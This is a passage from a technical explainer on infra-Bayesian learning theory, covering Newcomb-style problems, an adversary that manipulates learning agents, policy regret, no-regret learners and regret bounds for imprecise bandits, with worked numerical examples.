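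Murphy does better to lie in some rounds and tell the truth in the rest. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 500 rounds, he should lie in about 100, which gives the one-boxer an average loss of about 0.07. An agent that always two-boxes has an average loss of 0.99 however long the game lasts. As the number of rounds grows, the one-boxer's worst-case average loss falls towards 0.001, its loss when Omega always predicts it correctly. The post states a general theorem that, for a pseudocausal problem, the smallest worst-case loss under the law tends to the smallest loss in the problem itself, and policies that are optimal for the law in the limit are also optimal for the problem.

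Kosoy leans towards the view that nobody should expect an agent to succeed without pseudocausality. An agent that sees something impossible under one of its hypotheses has to drop that hypothesis, so nobody can expect it to follow the plan that is best under that hypothesis for the impossible case. One critic replied that he expected more of a learning agent. Kosoy and Appel's sequence does include a way to represent the noiseless problem, in which the untested situation has an infinitely small probability and even that much Nirvana is enough to deter Murphy. This works only because the reward is infinite, since a finite reward with an infinitely small probability would not deter him.

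### An experiment with an imperfect predictor

Aryal and colleagues programmed an infra-Bayesian agent and gave it Newcomb's problem with a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, from 0.5 (pure guesswork) to 1 (perfect). The agent picks a probability $p$ of one-boxing. The predictor reads $p$ and predicts one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)$. The opaque box is worth 10 times this probability on average, and two-boxing adds 1, so the expected reward is

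$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big] + (1-p) \;=\; 11 - 10\alpha + p\,(20\alpha - 11).$$

When $\alpha$ is above 0.55, the factor $20\alpha - 11$ is positive, so the agent does best by always one-boxing, for an expected reward of $10\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is below 0.55, the agent does best by always two-boxing, for an expected reward of $11 - 10\alpha$. At exactly 0.55, every $p$ gives an expected reward of 5.5. The predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip for one-boxing to be better, because the opaque box may hold ten times as much as the transparent one.

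The agent compared a grid of values of $p$ and chose the one with the highest worst-case expected reward. Its choices and rewards, averaged over 1,000 episodes, matched the optimum at each accuracy tested, including the switch at 0.55. The same approach found the best policies in other problems with predictors, some of which require the agent to randomise.

This shows that the program works, but it is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The agent received the whole reward table and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and Aryal and colleagues state that there was nothing for it to learn. (The bandit experiments in the same paper, covered in a later section, do include uncertainty.) Each policy determined a single distribution over outcomes, so Murphy had no choices to make and the worst case was just the expected reward. Any agent that knew the formula above and maximised it over $p$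 would have done equally well. The agent didn't need the rule about wrong predictions either, since the formula already makes the prediction depend on the policy.

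## How Murphy exploits a policy that learns

An agent that does not know which law holds has to learn from its observations, so its later actions depend on what it has seen. Murphy influences what the agent sees, and because he knows its policy, he can predict how it will respond to each observation. Sometimes he causes the greatest total loss by keeping the agent's losses low at first.

### Greedy and patient counter-policies

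Under a greedy counter-policy, Murphy always picks the permitted distribution with the largest expected loss on the current turn. Murphy can also follow a patient counter-policy, accepting a smaller loss now to cause more later. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* says Murphy may do this if it "provokes the agent to learn a wrong lesson". The worst-case expected loss is a maximum over both kinds of counter-policy, so it can exceed the loss from greedy play.

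In the earlier game, lever $a$ failed with a probability from $[0.2, 0.5]$ and lever $b$ with probability 0.4. The bird had only one turn left after trying $a$, and Murphy did best by being greedy.

Now suppose the bird tries $a$ once and then plays the lever it has settled on for 20 turns: $a$ if the trial produced seeds, and $b$ if it didn't. If Murphy uses failure probability $p$ in the trial and 0.5 on $a$ afterwards, the expected loss is

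$$p + p\cdot 20\cdot 0.4 + (1-p)\cdot 20\cdot 0.5 = 10 - p .$$

| Murphy's choice in the trial | Trial | Next 20 turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (greedy) | 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 (patient) | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

If the trial fails, the bird loses 1 and moves to $b$, where it can expect to lose 8 more. If seeds come out, it loses nothing in the trial but stays on $a$, where Murphy can make it lose 10. So Murphy wants the seeds to come out. A bird that always steps on $b$ loses only 8.4.

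With $n$ turns after the trial instead of 20, the expected loss is $0.5n + (1 - 0.1n)\,p$. Murphy causes more expected loss by being kind during the trial when $n$ is more than 10. If the bird discounts its losses and sticks to its choice forever, the same is true when its discount factor $\gamma$ is above $10/11$, or about 0.91. The more an agent cares about the future, the more reason Murphy has to be kind at first.

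Murphy has to change the probability after the trial to get the higher figure. If he must use a single probability $q$ throughout, the expected loss is $29q - 20q^2$. This increases over the whole permitted range, so he picks 0.5 and gets 9.5. Fixing 0.2 would keep the bird on $a$ most of the time, but the expected loss would be only 5. He can schedule the change in advance, using 0.2 on the first turn and 0.5 from then on, without watching the bird, because he already knows what it will do with the result.

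### A longer trial and a longer commitment

One trial is too few, and a longer trial doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the bird has 1,000 turns. It tries $a$ ten times and then $b$ ten times, and spends the remaining 980 turns on whichever failed less often, choosing $a$ if they tie. Lever $b$ fails with probability 0.5. Under the law, Murphy can choose any failure probability from 0 to 1 for $a$, and can change it each turn.

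Murphy makes $a$ work perfectly during the trial. The bird loses nothing on $a$ and an average of 5 on $b$, commits to $a$, and then loses on all 980 remaining turns. Its expected loss is 985, compared with 500 for a bird that always steps on $b$.

A greedy Murphy would make $a$ fail from the start. The bird would lose 10 on $a$ and 5 on $b$, then almost certainly commit to $b$ and lose another 490, for a total of about 505. A Murphy who had to fix the failure probability of $a$ in advance would do best with about 0.68, which is high enough to increase the bird's losses but close enough to 0.5 that ten trials often fail to expose it. The bird would then lose about 550. Most of the damage in the patient plan therefore comes from $a$ changing after the trial, which no amount of trial data could reveal.

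Trying each lever 100 times would reduce this plan's loss to 850, but only because fewer turns would remain after the trial. The mistake is to stop learning, which the policies in the next section avoid.

### When deception pays

The recursion from the section on working backwards gives the exact condition. Let $g$ be the greedy distribution in some situation, $q$ another permitted distribution, and $W_{t+1}$ the largest loss that Murphy can still inflict from the next turn onwards. Murphy prefers $q$ if

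$$\sum_{s'}\big(g(s')-q(s')\big)\,\ell(h,a,s') \;<\; \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(q(s')-g(s')\big)\,W_{t+1}(h',s').$$

The left side is the loss he gives up now, and the right side is the extra loss he causes later. In the 21-turn game, he gives up 0.3 by choosing 0.2 instead of 0.5. This raises the probability of seeds by 0.3, and with seeds the loss over the next 20 turns is 10 instead of 8, so he gains 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

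The condition also shows that Murphy does slightly better if he lets $a$ fail once in its ten trials than if he gives it a perfect record. After one failure, the bird still commits to $a$ unless $b$ then has no failures, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. The failure adds 1 to the bird's loss immediately and reduces its expected later loss by $490/1024$, or about 0.48, which brings the total to about 985.5. With a second failure, the bird would also choose $b$ when $b$ fails exactly once. This is ten times as likely as $b$ having no failures, so it would reduce the expected later loss by about 4.8, which is more than the 1 that the second failure adds.

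If the bird tries $b$ first, Murphy can count the failures of $b$ and let $a$ fail exactly as often. The tie goes to $a$, and the expected loss rises to 990.

In an infra-bandit, deception works only through the agent's memory. If the bird always plays the same lever, its future looks the same after seeds as after a failure, so the right side is zero and Murphy has no reason to hold back. (Under a law with changing states, he may also give up loss now to reach a state where he can do the agent more harm.) A policy can also have a weakness that isn't worth exploiting. Suppose it makes a mistake that adds 0.1 to its loss each turn, but only while good and bad observations strictly alternate. If Murphy could otherwise make every observation bad, for a loss of 1 each, he would give up an average of 0.5 per turn to gain 0.1 by maintaining the pattern. Such failure modes matter more when the environment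 isn't hostile, as a later section explains.

### Policy regret

Researchers in online learning, which studies sequential decisions without assumptions about where the losses come from, met a similar problem in their definition of regret. Regret ordinarily compares the player's total loss with the loss that the best single action would have incurred on the same turns. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the player.

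In their model, the loss on turn $t$ is $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$, a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on every action so far. The player sees only its own losses. If $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are its actions, the two kinds of regret relative to always playing $y$ are

$$\text{standard:}\quad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\big],$$

$$\text{policy:}\quad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(y,\dots,y)\big].$$

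In the first, the adversary keeps reacting to the player's real actions while the player secretly plays $y$. In the second, the adversary reacts to $y$.

The two can disagree completely. Suppose the adversary remembers only the previous action and sets these losses:

| Previous action | Loss from cooperating | Loss from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.8 |

A player who always defects loses 0.8 per turn and has no standard regret, because cooperating on any single turn would have meant a loss of 1. But the defector has a policy regret of 0.6 per turn, since a player who always cooperates loses only 0.2. The cooperator has no policy regret, but has a standard regret of 0.2 per turn. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low standard regret, and the cooperator is a counterexample.

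#### An adversary that holds a grudge

In their first theorem, Arora and colleagues prove that for every player, some adversary makes policy regret grow in proportion to $T$. With $k$ actions, the player must choose some action $y$ with probability at least $1/k$ on the first turn. The adversary assigns every action a loss of 0 on that turn. On each later turn, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss is at least $(T-1)/k$, while always playing any other action would have given a loss of 0. The player's standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within each turn.

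Like Murphy, this adversary is constructed with knowledge of the player's algorithm. But no law limits what it may do, and it reacts to the player's competitor by the same fixed rule it uses against the player. Regret against a law instead compares two worst cases, and Murphy chooses a new counter-policy for each. If a law permits any loss at any time, Murphy can give every policy a loss of 1 on every turn, so no policy has any regret against that law.

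The difficulty returns if the agent has to consider two laws, one prescribing a grudge against $a$ and the other a grudge against $b$. Murphy has no choice under either law, and the minimax loss under each is zero. But however the agent chooses its first action, under at least one of the laws it has at least a 50% chance of losing on every later turn. *Performance guarantees* gives the same example with Heaven and Hell in place of the losses, and calls this kind of irrevocable mistake a trap.

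Arora and colleagues also describe a subtler deception than a grudge. EXP3 is a standard algorithm that gives each action a probability that falls as its estimated losses mount. An adversary can run a copy of EXP3 and set each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. All $k$ probabilities then drift towards equality, and the player keeps losing about $1/k$ per turn. A player who stuck to one action would do much better, because only that action would ever produce a loss. The adversary's copy of EXP3 would therefore lower that action's probability, and the loss would fall with it.

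#### Adversaries with limited memory

The positive result concerns an adversary that can react only to the current action and the last $m$. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm whose standard regret over $J$ turns is at most $R(J)$ and make it repeat each choice for a batch of $\tau$ turns, where $\tau$ is greater than $m$. At the end of the batch, the algorithm receives the average loss as if it were the result of a single turn. The policy regret is then at most

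$$\tau\,R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau .$$

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, scaled up because each of its choices lasts $\tau$ turns. The second covers the start of every batch, when the adversary may still be reacting to the previous one. The third covers any unfinished batch at the end. For EXP3 the best batch length grows as $T^{1/3}$, and the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a million turns, and an adversary that remembers one past action, the batches are about 47 turns long and the leading term of the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per turn.

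Murphy remembers everything, so this theorem doesn't apply to him directly. In an infra-bandit, the law protects the bird differently. Murphy can still remember that the bird once stepped on $a$, but the law prevents him from making $b$ any worse because of it.

Appel and Kosoy have a further reason for comparing worst cases. Work on adversarial reinforcement learning typically measures regret against the best action in hindsight, but an earlier theorem shows that in some robust Markov decision processes this regret must be exponentially large in the length of an episode. The theorem does not apply to regret measured against the minimax value.

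### Opponents with aims of their own

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much an "optimizer" can gain by repeatedly playing a game against a no-regret learner whose algorithm it knows. A learner is no-regret if its standard regret per turn tends to zero as the game gets longer.

The benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, the payoff the optimizer would get in a single round if it publicly committed to a mixture of actions and the other player gave its best reply. If no action of the learner is dominated, the optimizer can earn almost $V$ per turn against any no-regret learner. It plays that mixture, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best reply. The learner then has to settle on that reply.

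Whether the optimizer can earn more depends on the game and the learner. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the learner nearly always plays the action with the best total so far. The entries below are the payoffs to the optimizer and the learner, with 0.01 standing in for a small number that depends on the algorithm:

| Optimizer's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
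| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, but the optimizer can earn about 990 by playing Top for 500 turns and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. After the switch, Left falls below zero within about five turns. Middle gains 1 every turn but takes the whole second half to get back to zero, so the learner plays Right for almost all of that half.

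The optimizer, like Murphy, spends the first half preparing the learner for the second. But the learner ends with a total of about 0, and no fixed action would have given it more. Murphy cares only about the agent's loss, so the optimizer's 990 wouldn't matter to him.

On the turns when the learner played Right, Middle would have earned it 1 each time, or about 495 in total. This missed gain is its swap regret, the amount it could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't earn more than $V$ per turn in the long run against a learner whose swap regret per turn tends to zero. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, and to any no-regret learner in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

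#### What remains in zero-sum games

The last case is the closest to Murphy's, because he gains exactly what the agent loses. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, write the limit as

$$T\,v \;\le\; \text{optimizer's best total} \;\le\; T\,v + \text{learner's regret},$$

where $v$ is the minimax value of one round. The regret of a good learner grows more slowly than $T$, so the optimizer's extra gain per turn disappears in the long run. It need not be zero in a game of finite length.

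*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates this with penalty kicks. The kicker wins 1 for a goal and loses 1 for a save, and the goalkeeper leans towards the side that has received more kicks. If the kicker alternates between left and right, starting with left, the goalkeeper is evenly balanced before each kick to the left but leans left before each kick to the right. Suppose the goalkeeper uses multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that multiplies each action's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{payoff}}$ after every turn. The kicker then gains $\tanh\eta$ on average from each kick to the right, or about 50 in total over 10,000 kicks at $\eta = 0.01$.

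*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that no optimizer can gain more than $\log(m)/\eta + \eta T/2$ above the minimax value against this algorithm, where $m$ is the number of the learner's actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. For the goalkeeper, this limit is about 119 over the 10,000 kicks. A smaller $\eta$ makes him harder to manipulate but slower to learn. With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

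*No Coin Left Behind* extends such results to a wider family of algorithms. It also describes how the optimizer can gain passively, by repeating a minimax strategy while the learner is still giving up bad replies. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* studies a learner whose records contain random errors and whose step size shrinks over time. Under suitable conditions, an optimizer that knows the update rule can still gain on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so noise alone doesn't protect the learner.

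Unlike these optimizers, Murphy may see the agent's action before he chooses, and a law may give him different options in different states. The agent also may not know the law, whereas these learners can usually see what each of their actions would have earned.

#### How much patience can add

Planning the best exploitation can be extremely hard. Assos and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best total against a learner that always plays the action with the best record. Their proof uses the same round-trip puzzle as the proof for Murphy without rectangularity. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove the stronger result that, for a broad class of learners, no efficient method can guarantee a total within a certain fixed amount per turn of what the best sequence of actions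 would achieve.

Zero-sum games are much easier. The paper shows that an optimizer who plays the best reply to the learner's current mixture gets at least $v$ per turn. This greedy play therefore falls short of the best possible plan by at most the learner's regret.

The same argument works for Murphy in an infra-bandit. Let $v$ now be the smallest worst-case loss of any single action. A greedy Murphy inflicts at least $v$ per turn, whatever the agent does. By the definition of regret, a patient Murphy inflicts at most $Tv$ plus the policy's regret against the law, so patience gains him at most that regret. In the 21-turn game, the regret is 1.4 and patience adds 0.3. In the 1,000-turn game, the bird that commits after its trial has a regret of about 485, and patience accounts for 480 of it.

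## Learning policies that resist manipulation

In the 1,000-turn game, the bird lost heavily because it stopped learning after its trial. A better policy must come close to the minimax loss under whichever law holds, without knowing the law in advance.

### Regret and learnability

The regret of a policy $\pi$ against a law $\Theta$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L_\gamma] \;-\; \min_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi')}[L_\gamma].$$

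It is never negative, and a minimax policy has none.

An agent that has to find out which law holds will usually have some regret, because finding out takes time. But if $\gamma$ is close to 1, a few hundred turns of exploration carry little weight. A set of laws is learnable if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount rate, such that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\Theta) = 0 \quad\text{for every law } \Theta \text{ in the set.}$$

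The policy may depend on $\gamma$, so an agent with a longer horizon can explore for longer. The policy must not depend on the law. The laws must not depend on $\gamma$ either, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates why with a hot stove that burns the agent for about half its expected lifespan and turns things to gold after that. The agent could test this law only by touching the stove for half its life, and a larger $\gamma$ would also lengthen the test.

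A countable set of laws is learnable if every finite subset is, because the agent can list the laws, work with the first few, and include more as $\gamma$ grows.

The agent can also give each law a prior probability and follow the policy with the smallest average regret. If the set is countable and learnable, and every law has a positive prior probability, this policy learns the set too. A law with prior probability 0.01 contributes a hundredth of its regret to the average, so the regret against it is at most 100 times the average. Since the average tends to zero, so does the regret against that law. Such a policy is usually far too hard to compute, so most results concern simpler policies with low regret.

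### Traps

Some sets of laws are impossible to learn, such as the pair with opposite grudges in the previous section. In the version with Heaven and Hell, under one law, going left on the first turn leads to Heaven (no further losses) and going right leads to Hell (a loss of 1 on every later turn). Under the other law, the directions are swapped. The minimax loss under each law is zero.

An agent that goes left with probability $x$ has an expected loss of $(1-x)\gamma$ under one law and $x\gamma$ under the other. The larger of these is at least $\gamma/2$, so the larger regret can't fall below 1/2 in the limit as $\gamma$ tends to 1. More time doesn't help, because the first move determines all later losses. But a mistake that loses the agent 1 a turn for 100 turns adds at most $1-\gamma^{100}$ to its overall loss, which tends to zero.

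Each of the two laws is learnable on its own, since the agent can follow the minimax policy for it. But the best move under one law is a disaster under the other. A tiger conservation group would face the same problem if it didn't know whether a new measure protects tigers or kills them, because extinction is irreversible. *Performance guarantees* calls death the most notable real-world trap, and concedes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

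### Why infra-bandits are learnable

In an infra-bandit, what Murphy may do on a turn depends only on the current action, so no mistake has lasting consequences. A simple policy therefore learns every infra-bandit. The agent usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, but it also explores the others, less and less often, and never stops entirely. For example, it could explore on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the actions in rotation.

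Let $v(a)$ be the worst-case expected loss of action $a$ on a single turn, and let $a^*$ be an action that minimizes it. The minimax loss is $v = v(a^*)$. The agent knows neither $v$ nor $a^*$, and the proof has to show that its average loss still ends up no higher than $v$.

Every time the agent plays $a^*$, its expected loss given everything that has happened so far is at most $v$, because the law permits no higher expected loss. Murphy may base his choices on the past, so the losses need not be independent and the usual law of large numbers doesn't apply. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality still applies, and it shows that the average loss after $n$ plays of $a^*$ exceeds $v+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so after enough plays the average stays below $v+\varepsilon$ from then on, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.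 The agent will play $a^*$ enough times because it never stops exploring.

On a turn without exploration, the agent plays the action with the lowest average. That average can't be higher than the average for $a^*$, so it is at most $v+\varepsilon$. This bound holds whichever action the agent plays and however Murphy will respond to it.

**The total.** Consider the last turn on which the agent chose some action $a$ without exploring. Before that turn, the average loss from $a$ was at most $v+\varepsilon$. The turn itself adds at most 1, and any later plays of $a$ are exploration. With $k$ actions, the total loss over $T$ turns is therefore at most

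$$(v+\varepsilon)\,T + k + \sqrt{T} + T_0 ,$$

where $\sqrt T$ covers exploration and $T_0$ covers the early turns, before the average for $a^*$ has settled. Dividing by $T$ gives an average that tends to at most $v+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as desired.

The discounted loss is a weighted average of these running averages, with weight $(1-\gamma)^2\,T\gamma^{T-1}$ on the average over the first $T$ turns. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the weight moves to large $T$, so the regret tends to zero. The policy doesn't depend on a list of laws, so it learns all infra-bandits at once. It also works when Murphy knows its exploration schedule.

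#### The bird again

In the 1,000-turn game, lever $b$ fails with probability 0.5 and Murphy may give lever $a$ any failure probability, so $v = 0.5$. Suppose he lets $a$ succeed 500 times in a row. Ignoring exploration and luck, he can then make it fail about 500 times before its average loss passes 0.5 and the bird moves to $b$. The bird has lost about 500 in 1,000 turns, the same as it would have lost on $b$. Murphy needs an earlier success for each later failure, whereas against the bird that committed after ten trials, he needed only ten successes to cause 980 failures.

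In the short run Murphy can exploit bad luck with $b$. If $b$ fails in seven of its first ten trials, he can keep the average loss from $a$ just below 0.7 and the bird will stay on $a$. The chance of seven or more failures in ten is about 17%. A bird that stopped exploring at this point would lose almost 0.7 a turn forever. Further trials of $b$ bring its average back towards 0.5, and Murphy then has to lower the loss from $a$ to keep the bird there.

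The bird also has to explore less and less often. If the bird tried $a$ on every tenth turn forever, Murphy would make it fail each time, and the average loss would be 0.55.

Learning can be very slow if the bird explores only on square-numbered turns. If it plays $b$ only when it explores, it needs 4 million turns to try $b$ 1,000 times. After those 1,000 tries, the probability that the average for $b$ is above 0.55 is less than 1%. Exploring on about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ turns is a better compromise because it keeps the total regret to about $T^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

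EXP3, the algorithm from the previous section that gives each action a probability based on its estimated losses, does better still. An adversary who reacts to the agent's action is equivalent to one who prepares a reply to every action beforehand, so EXP3 guarantees a total loss at most about $\sqrt T$ above what $a^*$ would have lost on the same turns. By the law, $a^*$ would have lost at most $v$ a turn on average.

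#### Laws with changing states

Kosoy has proved a more general theorem, which *Performance guarantees* states without the proof. Any set of communicating laws with finitely many states is learnable. A law is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from one to the other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does. This condition excludes the tigers, and also Heaven and Hell, which the agent can't leave. The condition can fail even when a way back exists, since Murphy might be able to block it.

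### When there are too many actions to try

The proof for infra-bandits relies on the agent trying every action many times, which is infeasible if there are millions of actions or infinitely many. The actions must then be related, so that the agent can learn about some of them by trying others.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies laws that depend on a few unknown numbers. In one example, a city planner sets the traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and the expected total number of these trips is an unknown constant. The split between the two destinations may change from day to day for any reason, including the light settings. The expected number of trips on another road is a second unknown constant. A law fixes the two constants, and Murphy chooses the split. The planner has infinitely many settings to choose from but only two numbers to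 learn.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of plausible values for the unknown numbers. It is optimistic about which law holds, so it picks the values under which the best guaranteed reward is highest, and plays the action with that guarantee. The guarantee assumes that Murphy does the worst that law allows. If the rewards match the guarantee or exceed it, the agent has no regret, because the true law is in the plausible set and its best guarantee is no higher. If the rewards fall short, the outcomes are evidence against the values it picked. The agent repeats the action until the average outcome is far enough from what some plausible values allow, and then removes those values.

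Ignoring logarithms and some factors that depend on the shape of the problem, the regret over $T$ turns is of order $Z^2\sqrt T$, where $Z$ is the dimension of the space that describes the laws. In some problems with a clear gap between good and bad actions, the regret grows only logarithmically with $T$.

These results require each law to impose linear equations on the expected outcome. An equation can fix the probability of seeds at 0.3, but it can't restrict it to the interval between 0.2 and 0.5. Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. The bird can still learn such intervals, because it has only two levers and can try both.

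### From predictions to decisions

Appel and Kosoy give a method that covers many kinds of law at once. They use rewards between 0 and 1. A law $M$ gives a credal set $M(a)$ for each action, and $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of $a$. Regret is now a total over $T$ turns:

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T) = \max_{\theta}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big),$$

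where the maximum runs over all environments $\theta$ consistent with $M$. For Appel and Kosoy, a set of laws is learnable if some algorithm keeps this regret below a constant times $T^p$ for every law in the set, with some $p<1$. This is a stronger requirement than the one above, which sets no rate.

An "action" can also be a policy for a whole multi-step episode, and the observation is then everything that happens in the episode. Each episode starts afresh, so a mistake in one can't trap the agent in the next.

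#### The decision-estimation coefficient

On each turn the agent has a current prediction $\widehat M$, which gives a distribution over observations for each action. It would like to earn a reward close to the best guarantee on its list of laws. Failing that, it would like to learn that the guarantee is false. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well it can do one or the other. Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced it for ordinary hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy's version is

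$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\widehat M) = \min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[\max f^M - f^{\widehat M}(a)\big] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[D^2(\widehat M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The agent picks the probabilities $p$ of its actions. An opponent then picks weights $\mu$ for the laws, which may add up to less than 1, and tries to make the gap between guaranteed and predicted reward as large as possible. The condition on the right limits the weight of any law that the agent's actions would put to a serious test. The test is the squared Hellinger distance from the prediction to the nearest distribution that the law permits:

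$$D^2(P,C) = \min_{Q\in C}\;\tfrac12\sum_o\big(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\big)^2 .$$

If the law permits the predicted distribution, the distance is zero, and observations that match the prediction are no evidence against the law.

Suppose the agent predicts seeds with probability 0.6 from lever $a$ and 0.5 from lever $b$. The only law on the list guarantees at least 0.9 from $b$ and makes no guarantee about $a$. Stepping on $a$ leaves a gap of $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ and never tests the law, so the opponent can give the law its full weight. Stepping on $b$ leaves a larger gap of 0.4, but it tests the law, and the squared distance between 0.5 and 0.9 is about 0.106. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the law's weight can then be at most $0.01/0.106$, or about 0.095, so the weighted gap is only 0.038, compared with 0.3 for $a$. The agent should therefore step on $b$, since it will either get the seeds or soon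 have good reason to drop the law.

The algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, repeats this calculation every turn and drops laws that have strayed too far from the predictions. With probability parameter $\delta$, its regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG} \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the largest coefficient for any prediction. The number $\beta$ bounds the total squared distance between the predictions and the true law. The number $\alpha$ bounds their total optimism, the amount by which the predicted rewards exceed the environment's expected rewards. Both bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

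Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can learn the set in their sense. There is a gap between the two bounds. For a coefficient of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the upper bound is about $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is about $T^{1/2}$.

#### A market for predictions

The predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each law on the list has a bettor, who profits in the long run if the law is true and the market's predictions lie outside what that law permits. Another bettor is a pessimist, who profits when rewards are lower than predicted. Before each turn, the estimator sets the prediction so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Because the total is fixed, no bettor can profit forever, and this limits both kinds of error.

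The limit on optimism takes only a few lines. The pessimist starts with about half the money, and each turn multiplies this stake by $1+\eta x_t$, where $x_t$ is the predicted reward minus the actual one and $\eta=\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$. The stake can at most double, so

$$\ln 2 \;\ge\; \sum_t \ln(1+\eta x_t) \;\ge\; \eta\sum_t x_t - \eta^2 T ,$$

and therefore $\sum_t x_t \le 2\sqrt{T\ln 2}$. Over 10,000 turns, the predictions exceed the actual rewards by at most about 167 in total, or 0.017 a turn. The full bound $\alpha$ adds an allowance for chance that also grows as $\sqrt T$. For a finite list of $m$ laws, $\beta$ is at most $\ln(2m/\delta)$, so doubling the list adds only about 0.7.

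### Why averages can mislead

Appel and Kosoy warn that if an estimator predicts by averaging past outcomes, its optimism may grow in proportion to $T$. This happens with the lever that succeeds 500 times and then fails 500 times. At turn $t$ in the second half, the average predicts seeds with probability about $500/t$, but the lever gives none. These errors add up to about 347 over the 1,000 turns and would double if the game were twice as long. A law that permits any outcome from $a$ doesn't prevent these errors, because all these predictions are consistent with it.

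Yet the policy that learns infra-bandits uses such averages, because its proof needs them only as a measure of past losses. An average multiplied by the number of plays is the loss the agent has already suffered, and the proof adds up these losses and compares the total with $vT$. The bird that trusts $a$ is wrong about nearly every turn in the second half, but it still loses only about 500. Estimations to Decisions does use its estimates as predictions, since it chooses an action by comparing them with the guarantees, so it requires that they aren't too optimistic overall.

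The bookkeeping argument fails when actions affect later steps. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps per episode, in which the agent judges its first step partly by the average loss recorded at the second. Suppose the second-step loss is 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and 1 for the last 10,000. The average never exceeds 0.01, so the outdated estimates passed back to the first step add up to at most 100 over the last 10,000 episodes, while the real loss is 10,000.

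One remedy is to give recent episodes more weight, as Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, do. Their agent plays episodes of $H$ steps against an opponent whose actions it can't see. With $S$ states and $A$ actions at each step, and apart from logarithms and a small constant term, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{G H^5 S A\, T} + \frac{TH}{G},$$

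where a larger $G$ means faster forgetting. At $G=1$, which is the setting in an earlier algorithm, the second term is proportional to $T$ and the bound is useless. A large $G$ shrinks this term but leaves less data behind each estimate, and so increases the first. The best balance gives a regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

### How fast the agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy improve the dependence on $T$ for episodic problems, and the dependence on dimension for Kosoy's linear bandits. Leaving out logarithms, the bounds are:

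| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of $H$ steps | $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$ (Tian and colleagues) | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ |
| Linear bandits of dimension $Z$ | order $Z^2\sqrt T$ (Kosoy) | order $Z\sqrt T$ |

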